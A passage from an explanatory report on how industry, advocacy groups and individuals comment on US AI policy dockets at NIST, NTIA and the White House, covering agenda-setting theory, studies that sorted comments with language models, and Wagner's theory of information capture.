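# What industry comments to standards bodies show about who sets the agenda for AI risk and AI testing

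## How governments ask for comments on AI, and what agenda setting means

Before a government agency sets policy on a technical subject, it often publishes a notice inviting anyone to comment in writing by a set date, and files the comments in a public record called a docket. US federal agencies have done this for most of their major documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Comments come from AI companies and the associations that lobby for them, as well as from universities, campaign groups, state governments and private citizens. Many go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department that develops tests and writes guidance but cannot order AI companies to do anything.

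Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight. A 2025 Texas statute gives a defence to firms that find their own violations through internal review while substantially following NIST's profile of generative AI risks. In the European Union, a firm that follows officially recognised standards from the private bodies CEN and CENELEC is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. Whoever decides which risks and accompanying tests go into these documents therefore affects what firms later have to show. Comments are one of the few places where outsiders can see firms try to influence that choice.

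### From notice to published document

NIST's work under Executive Order 14110 went through every stage of this process. President Biden signed the order in October 2023 and gave NIST several tasks, including guidance on generative AI and on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. That December, NIST published a request for information (RFI), a notice that contains questions but no proposed text. Comments closed on 2 February 2024, and NIST posted a list of 242 submissions, most dated that day. NIST then released drafts for further comment in April 2024 and published the final profile of generative AI risks in July.

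*Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains that agencies generally use requests for information (RFIs) while they are still deciding whether to act and, if so, what general approach to take. Commenters can therefore argue over what the problem is. Once an agency has tentative options, it can issue an advance notice of proposed rulemaking to ask which one to propose. By the time it publishes a proposed rule, the agency has named its legal authority and set out the terms or the subject of a binding rule, and commenters argue over those terms.

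A draft standard or draft guidance gives commenters a full text, and they usually go through it clause by clause and suggest replacement wording. NIST has one such draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, on how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system. A firm can dispute the proposed methods for measuring uplift, but it is rather late to persuade NIST that it should have worked on measuring something else, such as discrimination in hiring. Private standards bodies also hold votes on drafts. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, national member bodies vote on a draft and attach their comments, and a firm that wants a say normally works through its national committee.

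A published docket is an edited record of the comments an agency received. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, posted 10,068 responses on its *Comments Received in Response to* page for the 2025 AI Action Plan after removing duplicates, off-topic submissions and proprietary or sensitive personal information. Some agencies also don't post every comment. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) assembled 40 AI dockets from ten federal agencies and had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that were not public.

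### How far the duty to consider comments reaches

Congress set the procedure for binding rules in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under section 553, reproduced on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, an agency must publish notice of a proposed rule and let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering these submissions, it must include in the final rule a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. That passage does not use the word "respond", but courts added the duty, and the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015) that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. The duty is enforceable because people who believe that an agency broke the procedure can seek review in court, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) point out in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*.

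Very little of this applies to an RFI, because the duties in section 553 begin with a proposed rule and an RFI does not propose one. NIST's voluntary guidance is exempt for a slightly different reason. Congress exempted interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment, unless another statute requires a notice or hearing, and a document that binds nobody is at most one of those. The Court applied this exemption in *Perez* when it held that the Labor Department could reverse an interpretive rule without first asking for comments. This is an inference from the statute, not a ruling about NIST, but it is hard to see what a court would enforce if NIST ignored every reply to an RFI.

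ACUS recommended that agencies review the comments they receive on an RFI and explain, in any proposed rule that follows, how those comments influenced the proposal. The recommendation is only advice, and it does not cover the best-known AI requests, which led to a framework, a report and a plan rather than proposed rules. When an agency does not have to reply to comments, it also leaves less of a record of how it used them. A researcher tracing a comment on a binding rule can start from the agency's published responses, but for most NIST guidance the researcher has to compare the comments with the finished text and look for similarities.

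Section 553 also does not apply to matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts", and federal money for outside AI evaluations is awarded mostly through grants and contracts. Some departments used to take comment on such matters anyway. The Department of Health and Human Services did so under a policy dating from 1971, which it dropped in March 2025, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz. They also cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, according to which agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules they issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. Courts have not always allowed this. Early in 2026 a federal district court struck down parts of an immigration-appeals rule that the Justice Department had issued without prior comment, and the government has appealed. Even so, the difference between a rule, for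 which agencies must consider comments, and an RFI, for which they need not, is smaller in practice than the statute suggests.

### Standards bodies, consortia and NIST's testing centre

NIST is a public standards body that answers to the Commerce Secretary, and its own staff write its guidance. IEEE, the engineers' association, is a private standards body. Volunteers, many of them employees of interested firms, draft its standards in working groups and approve them by ballot. The two kinds of body deal with each other regularly. In January 2024, IEEE sent NIST a comment on the tasks under Executive Order 14110. In its AI agent initiative of February 2026, NIST pledged to facilitate "industry-led development of agent standards" and American leadership in international standards bodies. A large firm can therefore try to influence standards both by writing to NIST about what needs a standard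 and by sending an engineer to the committee that writes one.

Firms also act through trade associations and technical consortia. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association that argues for technology companies' positions before governments. MLCommons is a technical consortium in which companies and academics build benchmarks, including widely used speed tests for AI hardware and a test of how often chatbots produce harmful answers. Both filed comments with NIST on 2 February 2024. Their interests may differ, since ITI has members' positions to defend, while MLCommons has tests that an agency might adopt or recommend. Tran and colleagues sort commenters into six types and put trade associations and coalitions in the same one, so their totals cannot show whether the two kinds of group behave differently.

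NIST also runs a consortium. The National (2026) reported that NIST renamed it in late May 2026, said it would continue some of its previous work, and asked organisations that wanted to join to send letters of interest. Companies can join, but the consortium is neither a lobby nor an independent maker of specifications, because a government agency convenes it.

The centre at NIST that tests advanced AI has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, announcing the change on 3 June according to Carvao (2025), a commentator writing the next day. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. By 8 November, an Associated Press report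 on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described CAISI as the centre's name "until recently". According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. A search of federal notices for "artificial intelligence" may therefore miss new ones.

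The centre's remit affects the agenda more directly than its name does. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the phrase. On the same page, NIST directs the centre's national-security evaluations to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Anyone who wants the centre to test for something else, such as biased decisions or effects on children, is asking for work on risks that NIST does not name there.

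### The main American dockets on AI

Five federal requests between 2021 and 2026 drew comments from much of the AI industry:

- July 2021: NIST asked what a risk management framework for AI should contain. It published the framework in January 2023.
- April 2023: The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked about audits, assessments and other means of holding AI developers accountable. Its report followed in March 2024.
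- December 2023 to February 2024: NIST asked about its tasks under Executive Order 14110, including generative AI, red-teaming, synthetic content and international standards.
- February to March 2025: The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for priorities for an AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July 2025.
- January 2026: CAISI asked how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own.

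These notices invited different answers. In 2023, NIST assumed that generative AI carries risks and asked how to manage them. The 2025 request, as NITRD summarises it, was for actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. A company that wrote at length about harms in 2024 and about competitiveness in 2025 may have changed its mind or may only have answered the questions it was asked.

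### Agenda setting, non-decisions and capture

Agenda setting is influence over which problems and options officials consider, rather than which option they pick. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made the classic statement of the idea in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), where he wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". A society always has more conflicts than its government can take up. Every political organisation lets some of them in and shuts others out, a selection Schattschneider called the mobilisation of bias. A group that helped choose which conflicts were taken up may still do well even if it loses most of them.

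Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the point to criticize how their colleagues measured power. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by looking at who prevailed in contested decisions. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that such a study would miss somebody who keeps a threatening issue from ever coming up. They called this outcome, in which nobody ever has to decide the issue, a non-decision. Critics replied that an unlimited number of things fail to happen in any city, and that a researcher could attribute whichever absence suited the theory to power. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz conceded part of this, holding that a researcher must find a grievance, open or hidden, and should presume consensus if there is none.

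In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson studied political inaction by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated, did not pass one until 1962. The company hardly needed to say anything, because local politicians guessed how it would react. Influence of this kind leaves no comment in a docket, so researchers who rely on dockets can miss it. The way they select dockets can also hide it. Tran and colleagues kept only dockets that led to some government response. That rule is sensible for a study of evidence that agencies took seriously, but it excludes any request for comments after which an agency quietly dropped the subject.

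John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) better explains what comments can plausibly do. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He distinguished the agenda, which is the set of subjects officials pay serious attention to, from the alternatives, which are the options they weigh once a subject is on the agenda. Presidents and other prominent politicians had the most influence on the agenda. Specialists, including academics, civil servants and lobbyists, had more effect on the alternatives, and interest groups put much of their effort into blocking proposals. A subject advanced when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincided.

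In AI, RFIs come late for agenda setting in the broad sense, because a presidential order had already fixed the subject of both the 2023 and the 2025 request. The requests left open which risks count within the subject, how to test for them and who should do the testing. In Kingdon's terms these are alternatives, but the difference is small for a group concerned with one particular risk, because if that risk never makes the list, it is off the agenda.

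Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than agenda setting, because it means that an industry has steered public rules towards its own interests and away from the public's. A civil-rights group that gets a new harm into a NIST framework has set part of the agenda, but it has not captured the framework. An industry can also capture a rule whose subject its opponents chose, by shaping the details. Showing agenda setting requires evidence of what officials considered and how it came before them. Showing capture also requires evidence that the result departs from the public interest and that the industry caused this. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The same caution applies to information capture, in which a party gains control through the volume and complexity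 of what it submits.

### When silence counts as an omission

Comments are short, and firms have reasons for leaving things out other than wanting to hide them. Three checks help to tell whether an omission is meaningful.

A company's failure to mention a risk means more if the agency asked about it. If NIST asked directly about synthetic images of abuse and a maker of image generators answered every other question, the omission needs explaining. If the agency asked only about securing agents against attack, a firm that does not mention job losses has kept to the subject. Omissions are harder to judge when the request is open-ended. ACUS advises agencies both to pose detailed questions and to make clear that they welcome input on other matters. Where an agency has done so, the lack of a specific question is a weaker excuse for leaving out a risk.

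A commenter's silence on a subject means more if comparable commenters raised it. The commenters must be alike, as Crenson's two steel towns were. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Entertainment Software Association both answered NIST in February 2024, but there is no reason to expect the video-game industry to write about engineered viruses. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI answered the same notice, and all five develop large general-purpose models. If four of them discussed a danger and the fifth did not, the omission would be worth noticing. This check fails when a whole industry stays silent. Then only the agency's own questions, or comments from outside the industry, can show that the subject was there to be raised.

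If the answer to either question is yes, the silence counts as an omission. What the omission means depends on whether the firm raised the risk elsewhere. A developer whose published safety policy treats biological weapons as a leading danger cannot have left them out of a comment through ignorance. It may have judged that the agency already knew, or preferred not to invite rules on the matter, and the comment alone doesn't show which. A company may also leave a topic to its trade association's comment in the same docket. In that case the agency still received the point, and it would be a mistake to count the company's silence as an attempt to keep the risk off the agenda.

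## Which risks each group raises: studies of thousands of comments

Few research teams can read 10,068 comments closely, so studies of the 2025 Action Plan docket rely heavily on software to sort them. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), all at Harvard, read 45 submissions themselves and had a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, label the whole docket. Their paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the administration published its plan.

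### Six worldviews

Carvão and colleagues did not count risks directly. They sorted comments by "worldview", using six types that Carvão had set out earlier that year with other co-authors:

- Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation. In the authors' own reading, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and several venture capital firms belong here.
- Responsible AI advocates stress fairness, accountability and transparency. Microsoft and IBM are examples, though both prefer voluntary measures.
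- Open AI innovators favour open-source models and shared data. Meta and IBM appear again.
- Safety advocates put long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI first. Anthropic is the main example.
- Public interest AI covers rights, consent, civil liberties and equal access. The examples are campaign groups such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in competition between states. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all qualify.

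The researchers labeled the whole docket using a long prompt that instructed a language model to name each submitter, place it in one of three groups (Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society), choose a primary and a secondary worldview, and give a one-sentence reason for each decision. They also instructed the model to discard comments without a usable opinion on policy. They tried OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and kept Gemini because it cost much less. They then corrected a few labels by hand, including that of a Microsoft engineer whose personal comment the model had labeled Big Tech.

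The final set held 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society, after 485 were discarded. In the civil-society group, 463 comments had no valid second worldview, and none of the six types describes an opponent of AI. Most of those 463 attacked AI as a business built on stolen creative work or as a threat to jobs and the environment, and some wanted development to stop.

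The paper's findings about particular companies come from the 45 submissions its authors read. Sixteen were from Big Tech, five from other technology firms, four from venture capital, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and eleven from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. The technology companies broadly agreed that the United States should lead in AI, and many wanted one federal law in place of differing state laws. Most of the dangers they described were threats to these goals, such as foreign rivals, conflicting state rules and a shortage of electricity. True Ventures, an investor, called mandatory assessments of an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups".

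Carvão and colleagues do not give a number, but they found that industry respondents "rarely mention algorithmic discrimination or equity". The Leadership Conference, by contrast, listed people who had lost jobs, loans or housing because of AI systems, and people whom the police had wrongly arrested. IBM did bring up bias, but as a defect that outside programmers could find and fix in an open model. Advocacy for safety is also largely absent from the industry comments, with Anthropic a notable exception.

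How much these silences mean depends partly on the question. The White House had asked for actions to sustain American dominance in AI, so a cloud company that wrote about power lines was answering the request. Industry also tends to focus on economics when it comments on other subjects. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments across US rulemaking in general, found that 63% of industry comments centred on economic concerns, while labour unions most often wrote about safety (39%). The silence on safety is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI and Google, discussed safety in its response to the same request. It warned that a thief could steal an advanced model and wanted developers to test for threats to national security.

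Even here, the "safety advocate" category is loose. The prompt defined safety advocates by their concern with long-term and catastrophic risks. When the researchers read the comments themselves, they also gave the label to Intel for proposing security features in chips, though a company can sell such features without holding any view about catastrophe.

### Where the trade associations went

The prompt assigned "all trade associations or councils, regardless of the industry they represent" to civil society. That group therefore includes the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as well as the Leadership Conference. It also includes JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every private citizen who wrote in. The automated results for the three groups cannot show what industry consortia stressed or left out. They also do not match the authors' own reading, in which the National Venture Capital Association counted as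 venture capital, and so as part of Small Tech, although the prompt's rule places it in civil society.

The finer tags requested in the prompt included "Trade Group", and the extracted data is public, so another researcher could separate out the trade associations. However, that tag would still mix them with technical consortia.

For now, the paper's evidence on associations comes from the comments of six, including the Chamber, the Business Roundtable and the Business Software Alliance. They favoured voluntary frameworks and a single national standard, and they sounded more like established technology companies than like venture capitalists. The sample is small and may not be typical, because the authors chose the six themselves.

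A second study of the same docket, *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), treats industry associations as a separate group. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 comments submitted by organisations. It divided the organisations into ten types and tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics. Industry associations leaned towards infrastructure and deregulation. So did frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, but they also avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. IFP reports no such avoidance by the associations. They may have covered those topics about as often as everybody else, or the difference may have been too small to list.

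These results are relative: IFP compared each type of organisation with the others, and found that topics varied only "moderately" between them. The results also describe proposed remedies rather than risks. A recommendation about the security of AI models gets the tag "security" whether its author fears sabotage or hopes to sell a product. Each recommendation is counted separately, so a submission with thirty proposals counts for more than one with two. IFP also had a stake in the outcome, because it had filed its own proposals in the docket on the last day for comments (IFP, 2025).

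The IFP figures also help clarify who is in Harvard's "civil society" group. If organisations filed 721 comments and about 265 of those came from technology companies, other organisations filed only about 450 of the group's 9,318 comments, or about 5%. The studies may have classified a few commenters differently, but that would not change the conclusion that the automated profile of "civil society" almost entirely describes individuals.

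### How one rule changes the count

The prompt also required the model to label a comment National Security Hawk if it emphasised American leadership in the context of international competition, strategic advantage or the national interest. The model could not label such a comment Responsible AI, even if it discussed risk governance or accountability, unless it clearly focused on fairness or ethics.

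In an invented example, a software company writes, "To stay ahead of China, America needs AI that hospitals and banks can rely on. NIST should publish tests for dangerous errors, and developers should answer for the failures they miss." Two of the comment's three demands are about testing and accountability, so someone using only the definitions would probably label it Responsible AI. Under the rule, the opening words about China make it a National Security Hawk. The second label must come from the other four worldviews, perhaps Safety Advocate or Accelerationist.

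Suppose 20 companies ask for the same tests and the same accountability, but ten of them begin with the line about China. The rule changes the count of primary labels from 20 responsible AI advocates to ten responsible AI advocates and ten national security hawks.

The rule probably mattered more in this docket than it would have elsewhere, because a commenter could trigger it by politely repeating the request's aim of American dominance before turning to risks. The resulting error makes commenters look more interested in geopolitics and less interested in accountability than they were. It does not affect the authors' own reading, which counts Microsoft and IBM as responsible AI advocates even though they wrote a lot about leadership. The prompt was also muddled on related points. It listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase and "containment" under both safety advocates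 and national security hawks.

Another rule labeled comments about rights, consent or creative access as Public Interest AI. An illustrator who objected to companies copying her drawings would get the same label as a civil-rights group that objected to biased lending software. By IFP's count, about 95% of the individual comments concerned AI and copyright. A high share of Public Interest AI labels is therefore poor evidence that civil society as a whole was worried about discrimination.

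### How far to trust the labels

Carvão and colleagues checked their method by comparing the labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini. The group labels matched for about 99% of comments and the worldview labels for about 85%.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 97% of the retained comments came from civil society. Two models that assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 95% of the time. Researchers usually correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, defined as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If the test sample had the same mix, 99% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.81, which is good but well short of perfect.

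A bigger weakness is that two models can agree and both be wrong. If both followed the rule about American leadership faithfully, they would agree on every comment the rule misplaced. The prompt also seems to have been refined after the comparison, in which case the 85% applies to an earlier version.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used a stronger check. A model searched company documents for passages that acknowledged an AI risk and labelled each with one or more of 24 risks, quoting the words that supported the label. People then coded passages independently. Agreement between the model and the human coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 (kappa). A study that labelled comments this way would show the risks each commenter raised, which the six worldviews cannot do.

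Human checks can miss a problem too if they cover only the easy part of the task. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposed rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in the federal food-stamp programme. On 150 comments that people had labelled, the models told supporters from opponents with average accuracy between about 93% and 96%. But they differed widely in naming each comment's main argument. GPT-5.4 produced 237 different themes on average and Mistral-Medium 137. Changing the model altered the themes more than rewording the prompt did. Some of the difference between models is vocabulary, since two models may use different names for one idea.

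Najera and colleagues then gave the models a fixed list of 17 expert categories. The deepest disagreements disappeared, but the researchers argue that the list had only suppressed them. A comment can make two arguments even if a model assigns it to one category. The same objection applies to the Harvard design, with its six categories and two choices. Its lead author has since become more critical of the method. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that when commercial models interpret AI legislation, their answers vary with the prompt and the model, and that users can rarely see the value judgements built into them.

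Topic modelling, the main alternative, doesn't use preset categories. The software finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "artist", "theft" and "consent", and treats each cluster as a topic, which the researcher then names. In most versions the researcher also chooses the number of topics. If there are too few, a risk that only a handful of commenters raised gets merged into a larger topic. The method is also bad at distinguishing warnings about a risk from dismissals of it. "Bias audits would ruin small firms" and "bias audits would protect tenants" both add to a topic about bias audits, although only the second commenter is worried about bias.

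Governments have begun to sort comments with the same tools. Canada's innovation department used LLMs under human supervision to find common themes in its AI consultation. Individuals made up 83% of respondents. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports a separate keyword count of how often each theme came up. If a model overlooks a risk in a comment, officials who rely on its summary may never learn that anyone raised it.

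### The comments and the published plan

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling and word frequencies to compare the Action Plan comments with the plan itself. Individuals expressed strong concern about AI's effects on people's lives. Other groups, including academia and the private sector, wrote more about how AI should develop. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and it reflected individuals' concerns less.

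Karakanta and colleagues show whose topics the plan resembles, but their comparison cannot establish that the plan took those topics from the comments. President Trump's order of January 2025 had already made American dominance the goal, and companies and officials could both have taken it from there. Style may also contribute to the resemblance, because policy staff write both corporate submissions and government plans, so the two share a vocabulary not found in a short protest from a musician.

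Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations in 2025 and found that the two matched less closely. The plan includes frequent requests for AI education, job retraining, a bigger electricity grid and cooperation between government and companies. It omits three other common priorities: copyright guidance, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. According to Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan, even organisations that wanted faster development, as the administration did, saw some need for guardrails.

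The plan also contains priorities that few commenters had pressed. Only a handful of organisations had emphasised "woke AI", but the White House treated it as a leading concern and issued an executive order on it the same day. Under the plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, which many organisations had praised and asked the government to keep or extend. On this evidence, the clearest change to the government's own list of AI risks came from the administration's politics rather than from most of the comments. That fits Kingdon's finding that presidents have more influence over the agenda than lobbyists do.

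The IAPP article gives no counts for "many" and "numerous", and it does not explain how the comments were coded. It also groups companies, universities and non-profits together, so a request attributed to "organisations" may have come mostly from one of these groups. Privacy specialists may be especially quick to notice that the plan has no privacy law, though anyone can confirm this by reading it.

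### The 2023 request on accountability

If companies in 2025 kept quiet about harms only because nobody had asked, they should have said more about them in a docket that did ask. NTIA's April 2023 request for comment is close to such a docket, since it concerned how to hold AI developers accountable. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* covers about 1,450 replies to that request. Imbue, an AI company, had filed its own comment opposing an approach that most other companies favoured, so it was assessing its competitors' comments as well as the public's.

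Imbue counted industry groups separately from corporations. Industry groups sent 31 comments, corporations 52, non-profits 76, academics 27 and private individuals 1,262. A congressman and the Senate Judiciary Committee also commented. Corporations and industry groups mostly wanted self-regulation, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. Johnson & Johnson, for example, preferred rules that help companies find and fix errors over ones that punish them for the errors they find.

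In many proposals, companies recommended audits or transparency reports and assumed these were useful, without naming the harms they should prevent. Imbue does not count such proposals, but the pattern weakens the excuse that companies skip harms only when the government asks about something else, since a firm can answer a question about accountability at length without saying what it should be accountable for.

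Twenty of the 52 corporations used the phrase "risk-based" about regulation, meaning rules that are stricter for more dangerous uses, and only Imbue opposed the idea. Imbue objects that such rules favour impact assessments and internal controls over lawsuits and individual rights. It calls the corporate position a near consensus. Fewer than 40% of the corporations used the phrase, so that description depends on also counting companies that, like Microsoft, favoured the approach in other words.

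NIST came up in 27 of the corporate comments (52%) and 18 of the 31 comments from industry groups (58%), compared with 42% of those from non-profits and 37% of those from academic groups. Commenters who mentioned NIST's risk management framework or a similar standard always did so favourably. NIST thus had support both inside and outside industry.

Imbue used an LLM to analyze the individual comments and checked the model more carefully than Carvão and colleagues checked theirs. According to Imbue's *The need for trust*, the company first asked the model to list each commenter's concerns, but yes-or-no questions gave more reliable answers. Imbue staff answered the same questions for a sample of comments, and paid or volunteer crowd workers did so for a larger one. The company then revised the questions until the model and the people agreed well enough. For example, one early question combined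 loss of privacy with misuse of data, and the answers improved when it asked only about privacy.

The most common worries were about intellectual property and personal income. Deepfakes, misinformation and AI systems with the wrong values came up much less often, and bias and discrimination also ranked low. Two thirds of the comments described harm to some group, and 9% harm to the writer. Three quarters called for regulation.

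These commenters were not representative of the public. Of them, 21% described themselves as artists, compared with 1.6% of the American workforce. Imbue also points out that the request came from the Commerce Department, which may have encouraged people to write about income and property. The result still shows that companies were not alone in paying little attention to discrimination, since most private citizens who wrote to NTIA focused on other concerns.

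### Who comments in three countries

The mix of commenters differs by country and affects which risks a government hears about. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three consultations. NTIA's 2024 request for comment on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, drew 326 comments. An Australian paper on responsible AI drew 510, of which the government published 447, and a Colombian plan for AI drew 73. Aaronson and Moreno sorted the commenters by type and looked for signs that each government had used what it heard, but they did not count risks.

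Individuals sent 74% of the American comments but only 36% of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, where the consultation lasted about a week, academics sent 57.5% of responses, the private sector 24.7% and civil-society organisations 4.1%. Trade associations sent nine of the American comments, a small minority. In Australia they sent 30, or 6.7% (the paper's text gives 14.3%, which does not match its own count). Because more private citizens wrote in, a risk that mainly worries artists or tenants had a better chance of being raised in the United States than in Colombia.

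The American request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. An unanswered question is therefore weak evidence that the commenter wanted to avoid the topic.

Aaronson and Moreno rated the governments on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. They concluded that all three informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none was responsive. The evidence for this is strong for Colombia, which published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. NTIA's report mentioned the comments without showing how they had influenced it. "Not responsive" seems too harsh for Australia. In its interim response, the government matched public concerns with planned measures, including an expert group to design safeguards, and replied to points from Salesforce,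 an insurance association and an anonymous individual. However, the expert group was temporary, and nobody can tell whether the government would have set it up anyway.

### Risks by group, and where the studies disagree

The table covers the American dockets. "Not reported" means the studies contain no finding; the group may still have left something out.

| Group and docket | Risks or problems it stressed | Risks it seldom raised | Source |
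|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers, 2025 | Loss of American leadership, conflicting state laws, lack of infrastructure; for Anthropic also misuse and theft of models | Discrimination, civil rights, evidence of risks | Carvão and colleagues; IFP |
| Venture capital firms, 2025 | Compliance costs and legal liability for start-ups | Discrimination | Carvão and colleagues |
| Industry associations, 2025 | Conflicting rules, lack of infrastructure | Discrimination, in a reading of six | Carvão and colleagues; IFP |
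| Corporations and industry groups, 2023 | Regulation that is too broad | Specific harms, in many corporate proposals | Imbue |
| Advocacy organisations, 2025 | Discrimination, surveillance, lack of redress, use of data and creative work | Not reported | Carvão and colleagues; IFP |
| Think tanks, 2025 | Weak security, gaps in export controls | Not reported | IFP |
| Individuals, 2023 | Lost income, copyright | Bias, deepfakes, misinformation, AI with the wrong values | Imbue |
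| Individuals, 2025 | Copyright and the effects on artists | Not reported | IFP |

The studies of the 2025 docket disagree about which comments are worth counting. Carvão and colleagues discarded fewer than 5% of all submissions. IFP judged that over 90% of those from individuals were extremely short and without substance, which would be more than 8,000 comments. A one-line complaint about copied artwork offers little policy advice but still shows which risk worries the writer, so the more inclusive standard is better for studying which risks people raise.

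The IAPP and IFP studies also differ on how far companies accept rules. The IAPP study found some support for guardrails even among organisations that wanted faster development, whereas the IFP study found that frontier developers pushed for deregulation. Both findings can be right. IBM, for instance, accepted controls on the uses of AI that pose the greatest risk to people but opposed mandatory outside audits. Coders could disagree about whether that position counts as support for guardrails.

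*DOCKET* found that in rulemaking generally, individuals' concerns were more scattered than those of any other group, but in both AI dockets a large share of individuals wrote about creative work and income. Artists had an immediate grievance and many of them commented, but the studies do not establish how much of this was organised.

The most important disagreement is over who worries about discrimination. Carvão and colleagues attribute the concern to civil society, based on submissions they read from a few organisations. Imbue found that discrimination ranked far down the list of individuals' concerns in the 2023 docket, and individuals make up nearly all of "civil society" in the Harvard count. The concern seems to reach federal agencies mainly through advocacy groups and academics. If those few organisations do not comment on a docket, the agency might hear very little about discrimination.

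## What sources commenters cite

Commenters give agencies reasons to believe a risk is real, partly by citing studies, laws, news stories and their own reports. AI companies know more about their systems than officials do, which raises the worry that they could dominate a docket through their command of the details. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner gave the best-known account of how an industry might do this.

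### Information capture

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defined information capture as the use of excessive information, and the burden of handling it, to gain control over a regulatory decision. Older theories of capture depend on officials being open to political money or the promise of a job. In Wagner's theory, information can overwhelm even staff who are determined to resist an industry, whether or not anyone planned it.

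An agency must consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule. Courts generally refuse to hear an objection that a party didn't raise during the comment period, and they give little weight to vague ones, so a careful lawyer puts every plausible objection on the record with full documentation. In one case the record ran to more than ten thousand pages, and the judges called it "a sump". Reading and answering so much material is expensive. Campaign groups drop out, partly because donors and journalists lose interest once a dispute turns technical. The agency then hears from only one side, which is well informed and can also sue. Wagner blamed "filter failure", because administrative law doesn't limit the length of comments, whereas appeal courts limit the length of briefs.

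Wagner expected industry comments to be "more factually and technically oriented" than others, because firms have specialised knowledge and care about the details of compliance. The supporting evidence came from a preliminary study of federal standards for toxic air pollutants, in which industry sent more than 76% of the comments and took part in every rule. Public-interest commenters, a group that included state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half. In Wagner's theory, a poorly funded group can also capture a decision through information if the stakes are high enough for it.

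The theory fits AI dockets only partly. Many began with an RFI, which gives firms no rule to challenge in court and so less reason to file every objection they can think of. Wagner also thought much of the important exchange happens in private, before an agency proposes a rule or during settlement talks after it issues one. A firm that files a comment with little detail may have little to tell the agency, or may have already made its case in a meeting.

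### Counting citations in AI dockets

Tran and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested part of this theory on federal AI dockets in November 2026. They chose 40 dockets, containing 13,698 comments, from 208 search results. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text. That left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from firms. The remaining individuals had written at least two pages, so they are not typical of the thousands who sent a paragraph about copyright.

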